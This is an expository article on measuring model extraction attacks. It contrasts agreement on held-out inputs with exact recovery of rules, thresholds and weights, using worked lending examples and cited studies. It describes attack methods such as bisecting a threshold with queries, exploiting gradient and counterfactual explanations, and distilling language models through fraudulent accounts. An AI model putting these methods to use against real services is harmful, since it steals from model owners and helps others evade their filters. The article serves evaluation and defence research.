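# Measuring Model Extraction: Agreement on Held-Out Inputs and Exact Recovery of Rules and Thresholds

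## What model extraction is and what its measures count

Model extraction is an attack on a machine learning model that the attacker can use but cannot inspect. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records its outputs and builds a copy from them. In the standard setting, a company sells predictions over the internet. Anyone can pay to send inputs to the model, but the company keeps the model itself secret, perhaps because training it was expensive or because it could leak its training data. Spam and fraud filters are also kept secret because people who know how a filter works can often get around it.

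In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used their own accounts to train models on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, then attacked those models through the public interface. With only 650 to 4,013 queries per model, they built copies that matched the originals on every input they tested.

A copy of a model can be good because it gives correct answers, gives the same answers as the original, or contains the same rules and numbers. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. They ask researchers to state which kind of success they are claiming, because the usual scores "capture different objectives".

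### Target, surrogate and query

The model under attack is the *target* and the copy is the *surrogate*. Some papers call the target the "victim" or "oracle", and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the surrogate a "substitute model". A *query* is one input sent to the target, together with the target's response.

The amount of information the target model returns for each query strongly affects how hard the attack is. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of output, from lowest to highest: only the label of the most likely class, that label with a confidence score, scores for the top few classes, scores for all classes, and logits. Logits are the raw numbers a network computes before it converts them into probabilities.

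Some services also return an explanation. A feature-importance explanation shows how much each feature mattered to the decision, and a gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. A *counterfactual explanation* is a nearby input for which the target would give a different decision. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives an example from US census data in which a model placed a 33-year-old in the group earning $50,000 a year or less. One counterfactual moved the person into the higher group by changing the education to a doctorate, the capital gain from zero to 33,703 and the working week from 40 hours to 39.

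Explanations such as gradients can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. For a linear model, a single gradient gives the attacker all the weights. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, a surrogate for a small digit-recognition network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. They therefore object to calling every hidden model a "black box", because the phrase covers both a service that returns only labels and one that returns full gradients.

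### Three kinds of target

What there is to recover depends on the kind of model.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then tests, and a decision tree arranges such tests in branches. A lender using a rule list might refuse applicants whose yearly income is below 30,000, then refuse any others whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, and approve the rest. A *threshold* is the feature value at which a rule's outcome changes. The thresholds here are 30,000 and 40%. If a surrogate puts the income threshold at 30,500, its *threshold error* is 500. Tests on single features divide the space of possible inputs into boxes and give each box one label.

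A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and chooses the label by whether the total is positive or negative. With features $x$, weights $w$ and constant $\beta$, its boundary is the flat surface $w \cdot x + \beta = 0$. Logistic regression is a popular classifier of this type that turns the same total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

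Each query to a service that returns this probability gives the attacker one linear equation, because the attacker can invert the formula to recover $w \cdot x + \beta$. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, which $d+1$ linearly independent queries determine. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for models of this kind, and they put the cost at under ten cents at the prices Google then charged.

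A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates linear steps with a very simple non-linear one. The rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer computes its logits as

$$A^{(1)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(A^{(0)}x + B^{(0)}\right) + B^{(1)}$$

where the matrices $A$ hold the weights and the vectors $B$ the constants. As long as the same units stay switched on, the network behaves like a linear model. When a unit switches on or off, the slope changes. The decision boundary can therefore consist of many flat pieces joined at creases, and the number of pieces can be very large even for a small network.

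### Four goals

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish four goals an attacker might have. In what follows, $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ is the surrogate, and $f(x)$ and $\hat f(x)$ are the labels they give to input $x$, except where scores are discussed.

*Task accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\hat f(x) = y\right]$$

Here $D$ is a distribution of inputs $x$ paired with their correct answers $y$. The target does not occur in the formula at all.

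*Agreement* is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same label. In its general form it contains a similarity function $S$, which takes the value 1 when two outputs count as the same and 0 otherwise:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[S\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big) = 1\right]$$

Many papers, including this one, call the quantity fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues call it "extraction accuracy", although correct answers play no part in it.

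An agreement figure means little without knowing $D$ and $S$. The distribution $D$ may consist of *natural inputs*, which resemble those the target receives in use, or *uniform inputs*, drawn evenly from the whole range of feature values. Tramèr and colleagues measure disagreement on both. An attacker who plans to fool an image classifier with slightly altered pictures would care about agreement on such pictures. Whatever the distribution, the evaluator needs *held-out inputs*, which the attacker did not use to build the surrogate.

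The similarity function matters most when the output contains more than a label. A surrogate can match every label and still give very different confidence scores. Language models output whole texts, so requiring identical answers would be too strict. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares surrogate and target responses to 3,000 held-out prompts with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are, and averages the results. That average can be negative after the rescaling the benchmark applies, so a value of 0.9 does not mean "the same answer on 90% of prompts".

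*Functional equivalence* drops the distribution altogether. Surrogate and target must give the same output on every possible input:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \hat f(x) = f(x)$$

Here, "outputs" means everything the target returns, including any scores. A functionally equivalent surrogate agrees with the target on 100% of inputs from any distribution. But full agreement on a sample doesn't prove equivalence, because the surrogate may still differ on untested inputs. Establishing equivalence requires a *certificate*, which is an argument or computation that proves it over a stated region. For neural networks, this can be out of reach even when both sets of weights are known. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, and no known efficient method works for all networks.

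A functionally equivalent surrogate can also differ from the target in its internal structure. For example, the attack in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) can rebuild a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, as a single tree that makes the same decisions.

*Exact extraction* means producing a model with the same architecture and parameters as the target, $\hat\theta = \theta$. Jagielski and colleagues call this definition "purely a strawman", because different weights in a ReLU network can produce identical outputs, so no query can tell them apart. A usable goal is *exact recovery*, in which the surrogate contains the target's own rules, thresholds or weights, except for differences that no query could reveal.

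Jagielski and colleagues present the four goals as a spectrum from exact extraction, the hardest, to task accuracy, the easiest. The first three goals are in order of strictness, because an exact copy is functionally equivalent to the target, and a functionally equivalent copy agrees with it on every input. Task accuracy fits less well. A surrogate that agrees with the target on every input repeats its errors and has the same accuracy, so a surrogate that is more accurate than the target must disagree with it on some input.

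On the same inputs, the accuracies of two models can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, so a surrogate with 95% agreement is within five percentage points of the target's accuracy. Accuracy constrains agreement less tightly. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs may agree on as few as 80% of them, if their mistakes fall on different inputs, or on all of them, if they make the same mistakes.

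These distinctions are easily lost. In its guide to attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a functionally equivalent model as one that differs from the original but "achieves similar performance at the prediction task". That describes task accuracy, and a surrogate could match the description while disagreeing with the target on many inputs.

### One boundary, three lines

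Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, explain the difference with a drawing that has red crosses mostly on the left and blue dots mostly on the right. A blue line marks the target's decision boundary. It mostly separates the two groups but leaves two crosses and two dots on the wrong side.

Now add two surrogates. A green line runs at a slight angle to the blue one, close enough that every cross and dot falls on the same side of both. An orange line takes a different course and gets all the crosses on one side and all the dots on the other. Suppose there are twenty points in total:

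| Line | Task accuracy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (the target) | 16 of 20, or 80% | 100% |
| Green surrogate | 16 of 20, or 80% | 20 of 20, or 100% |
| Orange surrogate | 20 of 20, or 100% | 16 of 20, or 80% |

The orange surrogate is better than the target at the task, but it is a worse copy than the green one because it disagrees with the target on the four points where it corrects the target's mistakes. The green surrogate agrees with the target on all twenty points but is not functionally equivalent to it. The green line runs at an angle to the target's blue line, and the two models would label a new point differently if it fell in the thin wedge between them.

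Tramèr and colleagues noted in a footnote that a surrogate might predict the true labels better than its target does but match the target's outputs poorly. *RECAST* (2026), which proposes an attack based on counterfactual explanations, reports both accuracy and agreement because a faithful copy of a model with systematic errors reproduces those errors.

In many experiments, the gap between accuracy and agreement is still small. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier for small colour images that was right 95.75% of the time. With 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled images, their surrogate reached 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% agreement with the target. With 4,000 queries, the figures were 93.29% and 93.99%. When the target is nearly always right, a surrogate's accuracy and agreement are nearly equal, at least on natural inputs.

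That closeness makes it easy to read too much into agreement figures. The same researchers attacked a much larger image classifier, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. As a baseline, they trained a network on a tenth of ImageNet, a public image collection, using its public labels and never querying the target. On a lenient measure that considers a model's five most likely classes, this network agreed with the target 82.95% of the time. Replacing the public labels with the target's answers raised the figure to 84.18%. So most of the agreement came from the two models learning the same task, and only about one point came from extraction.

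### Theft, reconnaissance and other purposes

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers by motive. In *theft*, the attacker wants to use the target's abilities without paying for them. In *reconnaissance*, the attacker is preparing a further attack, such as finding inputs that the target will misclassify or working out whose records were in its training data. Jagielski and Papernot say that a thief would choose the orange line in the drawing and a reconnaissance attacker would choose the green one. The thief gains nothing from the target's mistakes, but a reconnaissance attacker may depend on them to get past the target.

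When the concern is theft, there is a strong case for measuring behaviour alone. A thief who wants the service doesn't need the original weights, because a surrogate with a completely different interior can provide it equally well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending its Claude models over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic, which is the injured party, also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Switching would make sense for someone collecting skills in coding and tool use from the best model available, but not for someone trying to reconstruct a particular set of weights.

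Agreement is also more practical to measure than task accuracy, because it requires only inputs and the target's responses to them. Task accuracy requires correct answers, which are often expensive to obtain, and the thief may be querying the target to avoid that expense.

Even reconnaissance often doesn't require the true weights. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown parameters by solving a system of 41,216 equations. This was a tenth of the number needed for a unique solution, so the true weights remained undetermined. The surrogate's class probabilities still differed from the target's by only about a thousandth. They used the surrogate to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training data, and the images were visually indistinguishable from those they obtained using the real model. The whole attack took about a twentieth of the queries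 needed to attack the target directly.

Copying a model's behaviour is not enough for someone who wants to know what is inside the model. For example, a competitor may want to know the income below which a lender refuses applicants. An applicant who plans to overstate his income by just enough needs the same number, and an agreement score does not provide it.

Auditors may want to predict what a decision system will do to a population, which requires agreement, or to assert that it applies a certain rule, which requires recovery. High agreement can mislead them about which rule the system applies. Aïvodji and colleagues describe earlier work on "fairwashing", in which a dishonest owner of an unfair model produces simple, readable surrogates that agree with it closely but are fairer. An auditor who relied on the rules in such a surrogate would wrongly conclude that the original model was fair.

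| Purpose | What the person needs | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a paid service | Good answers on the inputs the service receives | Task accuracy on natural inputs, or agreement where correct answers are missing; number of queries |
| Preparing further attacks | The target's behaviour, mistakes included, where the next attack will operate | Agreement on the inputs of that attack, comparing scores if the attack uses scores |
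| Learning a confidential rule | The rule itself | Exact recovery: which rules the surrogate contains, and the threshold error of each |
| Auditing a decision system | A forecast of its decisions, or proof of a rule it applies | Agreement on the people concerned, with disagreements broken down by group; exact recovery of any rule the audit asserts |
| Testing a defence | Evidence that a particular attack no longer pays | The quantity that belongs to that attack's purpose, with and without the defence, at the same number of queries |

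The answer in the last row depends on the other rows because, as Jagielski and Papernot point out, whoever defends a model must first identify the type of extraction to prevent. *RADEP* (2025), which proposes a defence, explicitly considers only attackers who want to copy what the target does, though it allows that they may be avoiding fees or preparing other attacks. It measures both the surrogate's accuracy on test data and its agreement with the target. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* likewise separates the surrogate's average accuracy on six tasks from the similarity of its responses to the target's. The separation matters because a defence that lowers agreement but not task accuracy may hinder someone preparing a further attack, while an attacker avoiding fees still gets a working service for free.

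## Why high agreement and exact recovery can come apart

Agreement is the share of inputs on which the extracted model matches the original, while threshold error is a distance along a feature's scale. An income range 6,000 wide may contain thousands of applicants or none, so neither quantity determines the other, even for a rule with a single threshold.

### One threshold

Suppose the target approves an applicant when a feature $x$ is at least $t$, and the surrogate approves when $x$ is at least $\hat t$. Take the case where $\hat t$ is larger than $t$. Below $t$ both models refuse, and from $\hat t$ upwards both approve, so they give different labels only when $t \le x < \hat t$. If $\hat t$ is smaller than $t$, the same argument applies with the two exchanged. Write $F(s)$ for the share of inputs whose feature value is below $s$. Then

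$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat f(x) \neq f(x)\right] = \left|F(\hat t) - F(t)\right|$$

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs that lie between the original model's threshold and the extracted model's threshold. Even a wide gap between the thresholds causes little disagreement if few inputs fall in it.

Suppose a lender that finances expensive cars approves applicants whose yearly income is at least 30,000. Of every 10,000 applicants, only 10 earn less than 30,000, and only 20 earn between 30,000 and 36,000. A surrogate with its threshold at 36,000, which is 20% too high, refuses those 20 people but treats everyone else as the target does, so its agreement is 99.8%.

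A phone company accepts customers aged 18 and over, and 8% of its applicants are 18. A surrogate with a threshold of 19 is off by only one year, but it rejects every 18-year-old, so it agrees with the company's rule on 92% of applicants.

| | True threshold | Surrogate's threshold | Threshold error | Agreement, natural inputs | Agreement, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 36,000 | 6,000 (20%) | 99.8% | 97% |
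| Age | 18 | 19 | 1 year (5.6%) | 92% | 99% |

On natural inputs, the age surrogate disagrees with its target forty times as often as the income surrogate does, although its threshold is much closer to the true one. On uniform inputs, shown in the last column, the income surrogate disagrees more often. When inputs are uniform between $a$ and $b$, the disagreement is $|\hat t - t|/(b-a)$, the threshold error as a share of the range. The table assumes incomes from 0 to 200,000 and whole-year ages from 0 to 99. Uniform agreement therefore measures the error in a single threshold, but relative to a range that the evaluator chose. With incomes up to a million, the same income surrogate would score 99.4%.

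Exact recovery also has to allow for differences that no query could reveal. If the phone company's form accepts only whole years, thresholds of 17.5 and 18 give the same answer for every possible applicant. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a tree's thresholds in steps of 0.001. A threshold rounded to that step works as well as the true one when inputs are recorded to the same precision.

How well an attack does on each measure depends on how the attacker chooses queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of learning one threshold. A learner given random labelled inputs needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ of them to reduce disagreement to $\varepsilon$, whereas the number of queries a binary search needs grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. An attacker who can make up inputs can bisect the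 income scale, and 18 queries narrow a range of 200,000 to less than 1. An attacker who instead sends the car lender 500 typical applications can expect only one to have an income between 30,000 and 36,000. That attacker may well end up with a threshold thousands too high and an agreement score above 99%.

### Rules left out

Most decision systems have several rules, and a surrogate may lack some of them. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has an income below 30,000, debt above 40% of income, or a bankruptcy in the past year, and a surrogate has the income and debt rules but no bankruptcy rule. The surrogate disagrees with the target only on recently bankrupt applicants who pass the other two tests. If 1% of applicants have had a recent bankruptcy, and nine in ten of those would be refused anyway for their income or debt, the surrogate agrees with the target on 99.9% of applicants.

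For any set of refusal rules $R_1, \dots, R_k$, leaving out $R_j$ causes a disagreement of

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[R_j \text{ applies to } x \text{ and no other rule does}\right]$$

In an ordered list whose rules can either approve or refuse, each rule decides the inputs that match it and no earlier rule. If a copy of the list omits one rule, that rule's inputs go to later rules, which may give some of them the same label. The copy therefore disagrees with the original on at most the share of inputs that the omitted rule decides.

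If we turn the target into the surrogate one change at a time, any input that the two models label differently must change label at some step. The total disagreement therefore cannot exceed the sum of the disagreements at each step. For example, a surrogate could lack twenty rules that each decide 0.05% of inputs and still agree with the target on at least 99% of inputs.

Ranking surrogates by agreement can even put one that lacks a rule above one that has the rule but gets its threshold wrong. Only 10 in 10,000 of the car lender's applicants earn less than 30,000, so a surrogate that approves everybody scores 99.9%, while the surrogate that has an income rule with the wrong threshold scores 99.8%.

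An attacker who learns from typical inputs will tend to miss these rare rules. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) illustrates the point with an urn that contains marbles of $S$ types. Drawing $2h(S + \ln h)$ marbles is enough to ensure, with probability above $1 - 1/h$, that the types missing from the sample account for less than $1/h$ of the marbles in the urn.

The result applies if each type of marble stands for the applicants decided by one rule. For a target with ten rules and $h = 100$, the formula gives about 2,920 labelled applicants. With probability above 99%, the rules absent from that sample together decide less than 1% of applicants. The guarantee does not limit how many rules are absent. If one rule decides 99.99% of applicants and nine others share the remaining 0.01%, about three in four samples of that size will contain no example of any of the nine.

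*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a related result for linear classifiers, where the learner receives randomly drawn inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled. If a share $p$ of inputs lies on the smaller side of the boundary, and $p$ is larger than the permitted disagreement $\varepsilon$, the learner needs at least on the order of $1/p + d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features. If 0.1% of inputs lie on the smaller side, the $1/p$ term alone is about a thousand labels.

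Choosing their own inputs often helps attackers, but not always. Jagielski and colleagues construct small neural networks that return zero almost everywhere. If each feature can take 256 values, as a pixel in an ordinary digital image can, a network with nine hidden units can confine its non-zero output to one input in 16.7 million. In the worst case, an attacker has to try about that many inputs to find a non-zero output. A surrogate that always returns zero agrees with the target on almost every input drawn uniformly at random, but reproduces none of its non-zero outputs.

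Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on decision trees produced imperfect copies that still had 100.00% agreement with the original on one kind of input. Their attack identified each leaf, the end of a branch, by its label and confidence score, so it could miss a split between leaves with the same pair. One tree, which classified email as spam, had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct pairs. The copy agreed with it on 100.00% of inputs with uniformly drawn word features, but on only 87.20% of test emails. The uniform inputs do not resemble real emails, and presumably few of them reached the branches that the copy had wrong. Another tree predicted people's happiness from survey answers. A variant of the attack, which left some features blank in its queries, produced a copy with 100.00% agreement on test records and 99.65% on uniform inputs.

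### The wrong feature

A surrogate can also agree with the target while using a different feature. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, and most local employers enrol staff in a pension after one year. A surrogate that refuses anyone without a pension will usually agree with the lender, but the two can disagree about applicants whose employers enrol staff earlier, later or not at all.

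| | Has a pension | Has no pension |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year in the job | 10 | 190 |
| A year or more in the job | 780 | 20 |

The surrogate approves 10 people whom the target refuses and refuses 20 whom the target approves, so agreement is 97%. But the surrogate has no rule about time in the job. Anyone using it to learn what the lender looks for would get the wrong answer, and a new employee who joined a pension early would still not get the loan.

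Now suppose a new law requires employers to enrol staff in a pension on their first day. Of the 200 applicants with less than a year in the job, 190 now have a pension, while nothing changes for applicants who have been in the job longer. The surrogate now approves 190 people whom the target refuses, and it still refuses 20 whom the target approves. Agreement drops to 79%, although neither model has changed.

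For many real prediction tasks, several models perform almost equally well while relying on different features, which makes such substitutions likely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes this pattern, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Performance here means task accuracy, not agreement between models, but models that are nearly always right also agree on nearly all inputs, whichever features they use.

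A well-chosen query can separate correlated features. The attacker can take an application that the target refused, add a pension, change nothing else and resubmit it. If the answer stays the same, the missing pension alone does not explain the refusal. An evaluator can remove the correlation by testing on uniform inputs, with each feature drawn independently. If half of the invented applicants have a pension regardless of their time in the job, the surrogate agrees with the target on only half of the applicants.

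Some features cannot be separated in this way. If a service calculates an applicant's age from the date of birth, no query can combine an age of 40 with a birth date 20 years ago. A surrogate that uses the date of birth and a target that uses the age can therefore give the same answers to every application the service accepts as input, and the difference does not count against exact recovery.

A change in the population can also expose a wrong threshold. If the car lender starts to advertise to people on lower incomes and 15% of its applicants now earn between 30,000 and 36,000, the income surrogate's agreement drops from 99.8% to 85%. If no group of inputs becomes more than $c$ times as common as before, disagreement grows by at most a factor of $c$, because the inputs on which the models disagree are themselves such a group. In this example, disagreement grows by a factor of 75, from 0.2%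 to 15%.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how agreement varies with the inputs in a case that favours the attacker. The target was a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. They trained surrogates on the target's own training images, using the target's answers as labels. Only the random choices made during training differed. The surrogates agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples (images slightly altered to cause mistakes) and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs.

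### Approximate and exact learning

Learning theory has long had separate definitions for these two kinds of success. Valiant's criterion is now known as *probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning. In modern notation, a learner receives random inputs from a distribution $D$ with the target's labels, and must produce a surrogate $\hat f$ for which

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

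The inner probability is the disagreement, so "approximately correct" means an agreement of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The outer probability accounts for the chance that the learner receives an unrepresentative sample. The learner must meet this standard for every target in a given class and for every distribution $D$, within a reasonable running time. The guarantee holds only if the learner is trained and tested on the same distribution.

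Valiant's original version is stricter in one direction, because the learned program must never output "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may still output "no" for a small share of the inputs whose true answer is "yes". If the target is a lender's refusal rules and "yes" means "refuse", the surrogate refuses only applicants the target would also refuse, but it may miss some of the target's refusals.

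Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares this criterion with *exact identification*, which requires the learner to stop and name a hypothesis that labels every possible input correctly. The learner has only one guess, and the definition does not depend on a distribution over inputs.

The learner in Angluin's setting can make several kinds of query. In a membership query, it submits one input and receives the label, as an attacker does with a prediction service that returns only labels. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong on any input, the learner receives one such input, called a counterexample. Otherwise, it is told that the hypothesis is correct.

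Ordinary prediction services don't answer equivalence queries, so an attacker cannot upload a surrogate and ask whether it is correct. The closest substitute is to test the surrogate on random inputs and accept it if no disagreement turns up. If the surrogate's true disagreement rate is more than $\varepsilon$, it passes $q$ independent tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. More tests can make this probability arbitrarily small, but passing them only shows that the disagreement rate is probably at most $\varepsilon$. Angluin shows that replacing equivalence queries with random tests turns a method for exact identification into one for PAC identification.

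Some explanation services provide a limited form of equivalence query. In the attack by Khouna and colleagues, the attacker specifies a box of inputs and requests a counterfactual, the nearest input inside the box with a different label from the box's centre. Any counterfactual the service returns disproves the hypothesis that the whole box has a single label, and if none exists, the hypothesis is correct for every point in the box. The attack can therefore guarantee functional equivalence, provided the service always finds a counterfactual when one exists.

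Exact identification can be much harder than PAC identification. In one of Angluin's examples, the target is a single secret string of $n$ zeros and ones, and an input is positive only if it is that string. Any method that relies on membership and equivalence queries may have to make $2^n - 1$ of them, which is 1,048,575 queries for a string of 20 digits. The number of random examples needed for PAC identification grows only in proportion to $n$, because a wrong guess is usually accurate enough. A surrogate based on the wrong 20-digit string errs on only two of more than a million possible strings, so its agreement on uniform inputs is 99.9998%.

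### Which conclusions hold

Exact recovery implies full agreement on every possible input, so changes in the population make no difference.

Almost exact recovery does not give a comparable guarantee of agreement. The phone company's surrogate has the right feature, the right form of rule and a threshold that is off by only one year, yet it misclassifies about 8% of applicants. The disagreement caused by a threshold error depends on how many inputs fall between the true threshold $t$ and the recovered threshold $\hat t$. If the density of inputs there is at most $M$, as a share of all inputs per unit of the feature, then disagreement is at most $M|\hat t - t|$.

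A surrogate that agrees with the target on every possible input is functionally equivalent to it. The boundaries between labels must then be the same, but the parameters behind them may differ. For example, if a target applies the rule "refuse anyone under 18" and then the rule "refuse anyone under 16", the second rule never decides anything, so an equivalent surrogate need not have it. Neural networks allow such differences too. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports copies whose outputs differed from the target's by no more than about $3\times10^{-14}$ on all but a billionth of inputs, but for some of these copies, the procedure for matching their weights to the target's still failed.

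Even 100% agreement on a sample, which the copy of the happiness tree reached, doesn't imply that the two models are equivalent or that the copy has recovered the target's exact rules and thresholds. The copy may even be a different type of model. Tramèr and colleagues used a neural network to copy a softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. The network had 111,005 parameters and the target had 530, yet the two gave the same label on 99.5% of tested inputs.

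### When agreement limits threshold error

Agreement does limit threshold error if enough inputs lie close to the threshold. Let $\eta$ be the disagreement and $p(x)$ the density of inputs at feature value $x$. Suppose $p(x)$ is at least $m$ everywhere within distance $r$ of the true threshold $t$.

If the surrogate's threshold $\hat t$ lies within that distance, the whole gap has a density of at least $m$, and therefore

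$$\eta = \left|\int_t^{\hat t} p(x)\,dx\right| \ge m\,|\hat t - t|$$

If $\hat t$ lies further away, the gap includes a stretch of length $r$ with a density of at least $m$, which makes $\eta$ at least $mr$. A disagreement smaller than $mr$ rules this out. So whenever $\eta < mr$,

$$|\hat t - t| \le \frac{\eta}{m}$$

A hypothetical lender has at least 0.5% of its applicants in every 1,000 of income between 20,000 and 40,000, spread evenly within each band. Its threshold is 30,000, so $r$ is 10,000 and $mr$ is 5%. A surrogate with a single income threshold that agrees with this lender's model on 99.8% of applicants has a threshold error of at most 400. The car lender's surrogate had the same agreement but an error of 6,000. Only 20 in 10,000 of the car lender's applicants earn between 30,000 and 36,000, or about 0.03% for every 1,000 of income, so the same calculation allows an error of 6,000.

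For features that take whole-number values, the density becomes the share of inputs at each value. If every age near the threshold accounted for at least 5% of applicants, a surrogate whose threshold was off by even one year would disagree on at least 5% of them. Agreement above 95% would then prove that the surrogate had the right age threshold.

An auditor with a surrogate and good data on the applicants could apply the bound without knowing the true threshold. The gap runs from the true threshold to $\hat t$, so the derivation also works if the density is at least $m$ within a distance $r$ of $\hat t$ rather than of the true threshold. In either version, $\eta$ is the true disagreement, so an evaluator with a finite sample must replace it with an upper confidence limit.

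When a model has several rules, the density near a threshold should count only inputs whose label depends on that threshold. For example, if a lender refuses everyone with an income below 30,000, its decisions on those applicants reveal nothing about its debt threshold. If other rules settle nine out of ten applications near the debt threshold, the relevant density is a tenth of the density in the raw data, and the same agreement rate allows an error in the threshold ten times as large.

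The derivation also assumes that the surrogate is otherwise correct. A surrogate might set the debt limit at 45% instead of 40% but have an extra rule that refuses most people between those limits. Its agreement would then be higher than the threshold error alone would allow. The bound also does not apply to a surrogate that lacks the relevant rule. The pension surrogate has no threshold for time in the job, so there is no threshold error to limit.

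A similar bound holds for linear classifiers if both boundaries pass through the same point and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around it. If the angle between the boundaries is $\theta$, the models disagree inside two opposite wedges, which contain a share $\theta/\pi$ of the inputs. At 99% agreement, the angle is 1.8 degrees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define the *geometric error* of a linear surrogate as the distance $\|w^* - w\|_2$ between the target's weights and the surrogate's, with both weight vectors scaled to length one. An angle of 1.8 degrees corresponds to a geometric error of about 0.03.

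Often, few real inputs lie near the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues trained surrogates for softmax regressions from labels alone and found less disagreement on test data than on uniform inputs with every strategy they tried. They concluded that the test points were, on average, far from the target's boundaries. Training tends to produce that separation, so the density condition is likely to fail on natural inputs for models that perform well.

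An evaluator who knows the true threshold can avoid this problem by choosing test inputs near it. For example, the evaluator could draw incomes uniformly between 25,000 and 35,000 and hold the rest of each application at values that would lead to approval. The density would then be one ten-thousandth per unit of income, so 99% agreement would limit the threshold error to 100. On the same inputs, the car lender's surrogate would refuse everyone earning between 30,000 and 35,000, so its agreement would be 50%.

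## How to measure agreement

The share of matching labels is easy to compute but can be misleading. If the target model gives more than 98% of inputs the same label, a surrogate that always outputs that label scores higher than one with 98% agreement.

### Choosing a distribution

The evaluator first has to decide which inputs the score should describe. Tramèr and colleagues use two kinds and define an error for each. *Test error* covers records like those in the target's training data:

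$$R_{\text{test}}(f,\hat f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} d\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a finite test set with $|D|$ records. For labels, $d$ is 0 when the two models' outputs match and 1 when they differ. Test error $R_{\text{test}}$ is then the share of test records on which the models disagree, regardless of the correct answers $y$, and agreement is $1-R_{\text{test}}$.

*Uniform error* is the same average over a set $U$ of uniform inputs:

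$$R_{\text{unif}}(f,\hat f)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U} d\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

Tramèr and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs uniformly at random and found that this gave stable estimates. With that many independent inputs, the 95% margin of error on any estimated proportion is at most about one percentage point.

Either the error on test data or the error on uniform inputs can be the larger, so one can't substitute for the other. In one experiment, a neural network rebuilt from 1,112 queries agreed with its target on 98.17% of test records and 94.32% of uniform inputs. The copy of the spam tree described earlier was perfect on uniform inputs but much worse on real emails. Readers also have to check whether a figure is an error or an agreement. Tramèr and colleagues give 99.16% as the test error of some neural network surrogates, but the context shows it must be the agreement.

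If the test inputs are adversarial examples, the evaluator should state which method produced them and how far it could alter each image. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and compares 12 that report *transferability*, the share of adversarial examples made to fool the surrogate that also fool the target. The maximum alteration in those 12 papers ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger alterations generally transfer more easily, so their scores are not comparable. Transferability also differs from agreement on the same images, because an image can fool both models but get a different wrong label from each.

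### Labels or probabilities

Matching labels is the usual test, but it ignores how confident the models are. To compare probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues replace $d$ with the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the two models' class probabilities:

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Suppose the target gives approval a probability of 0.51 and refusal 0.49. A surrogate that gives approval 0.49 chooses the other label, although its probabilities differ from the target's by only 0.02. A surrogate that gives approval 0.99 chooses the same label as the target, but its probabilities differ by 0.48. Counting matching labels favors the second surrogate, although the first would be more useful in an attack that uses the probabilities.

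The distance between probabilities can also distinguish surrogates with the same label agreement. Tramèr and colleagues' copies of logistic regressions matched every label on both kinds of input. A much cruder copy could have done the same, but the average distance between these copies' probabilities and the originals' was below $10^{-9}$.

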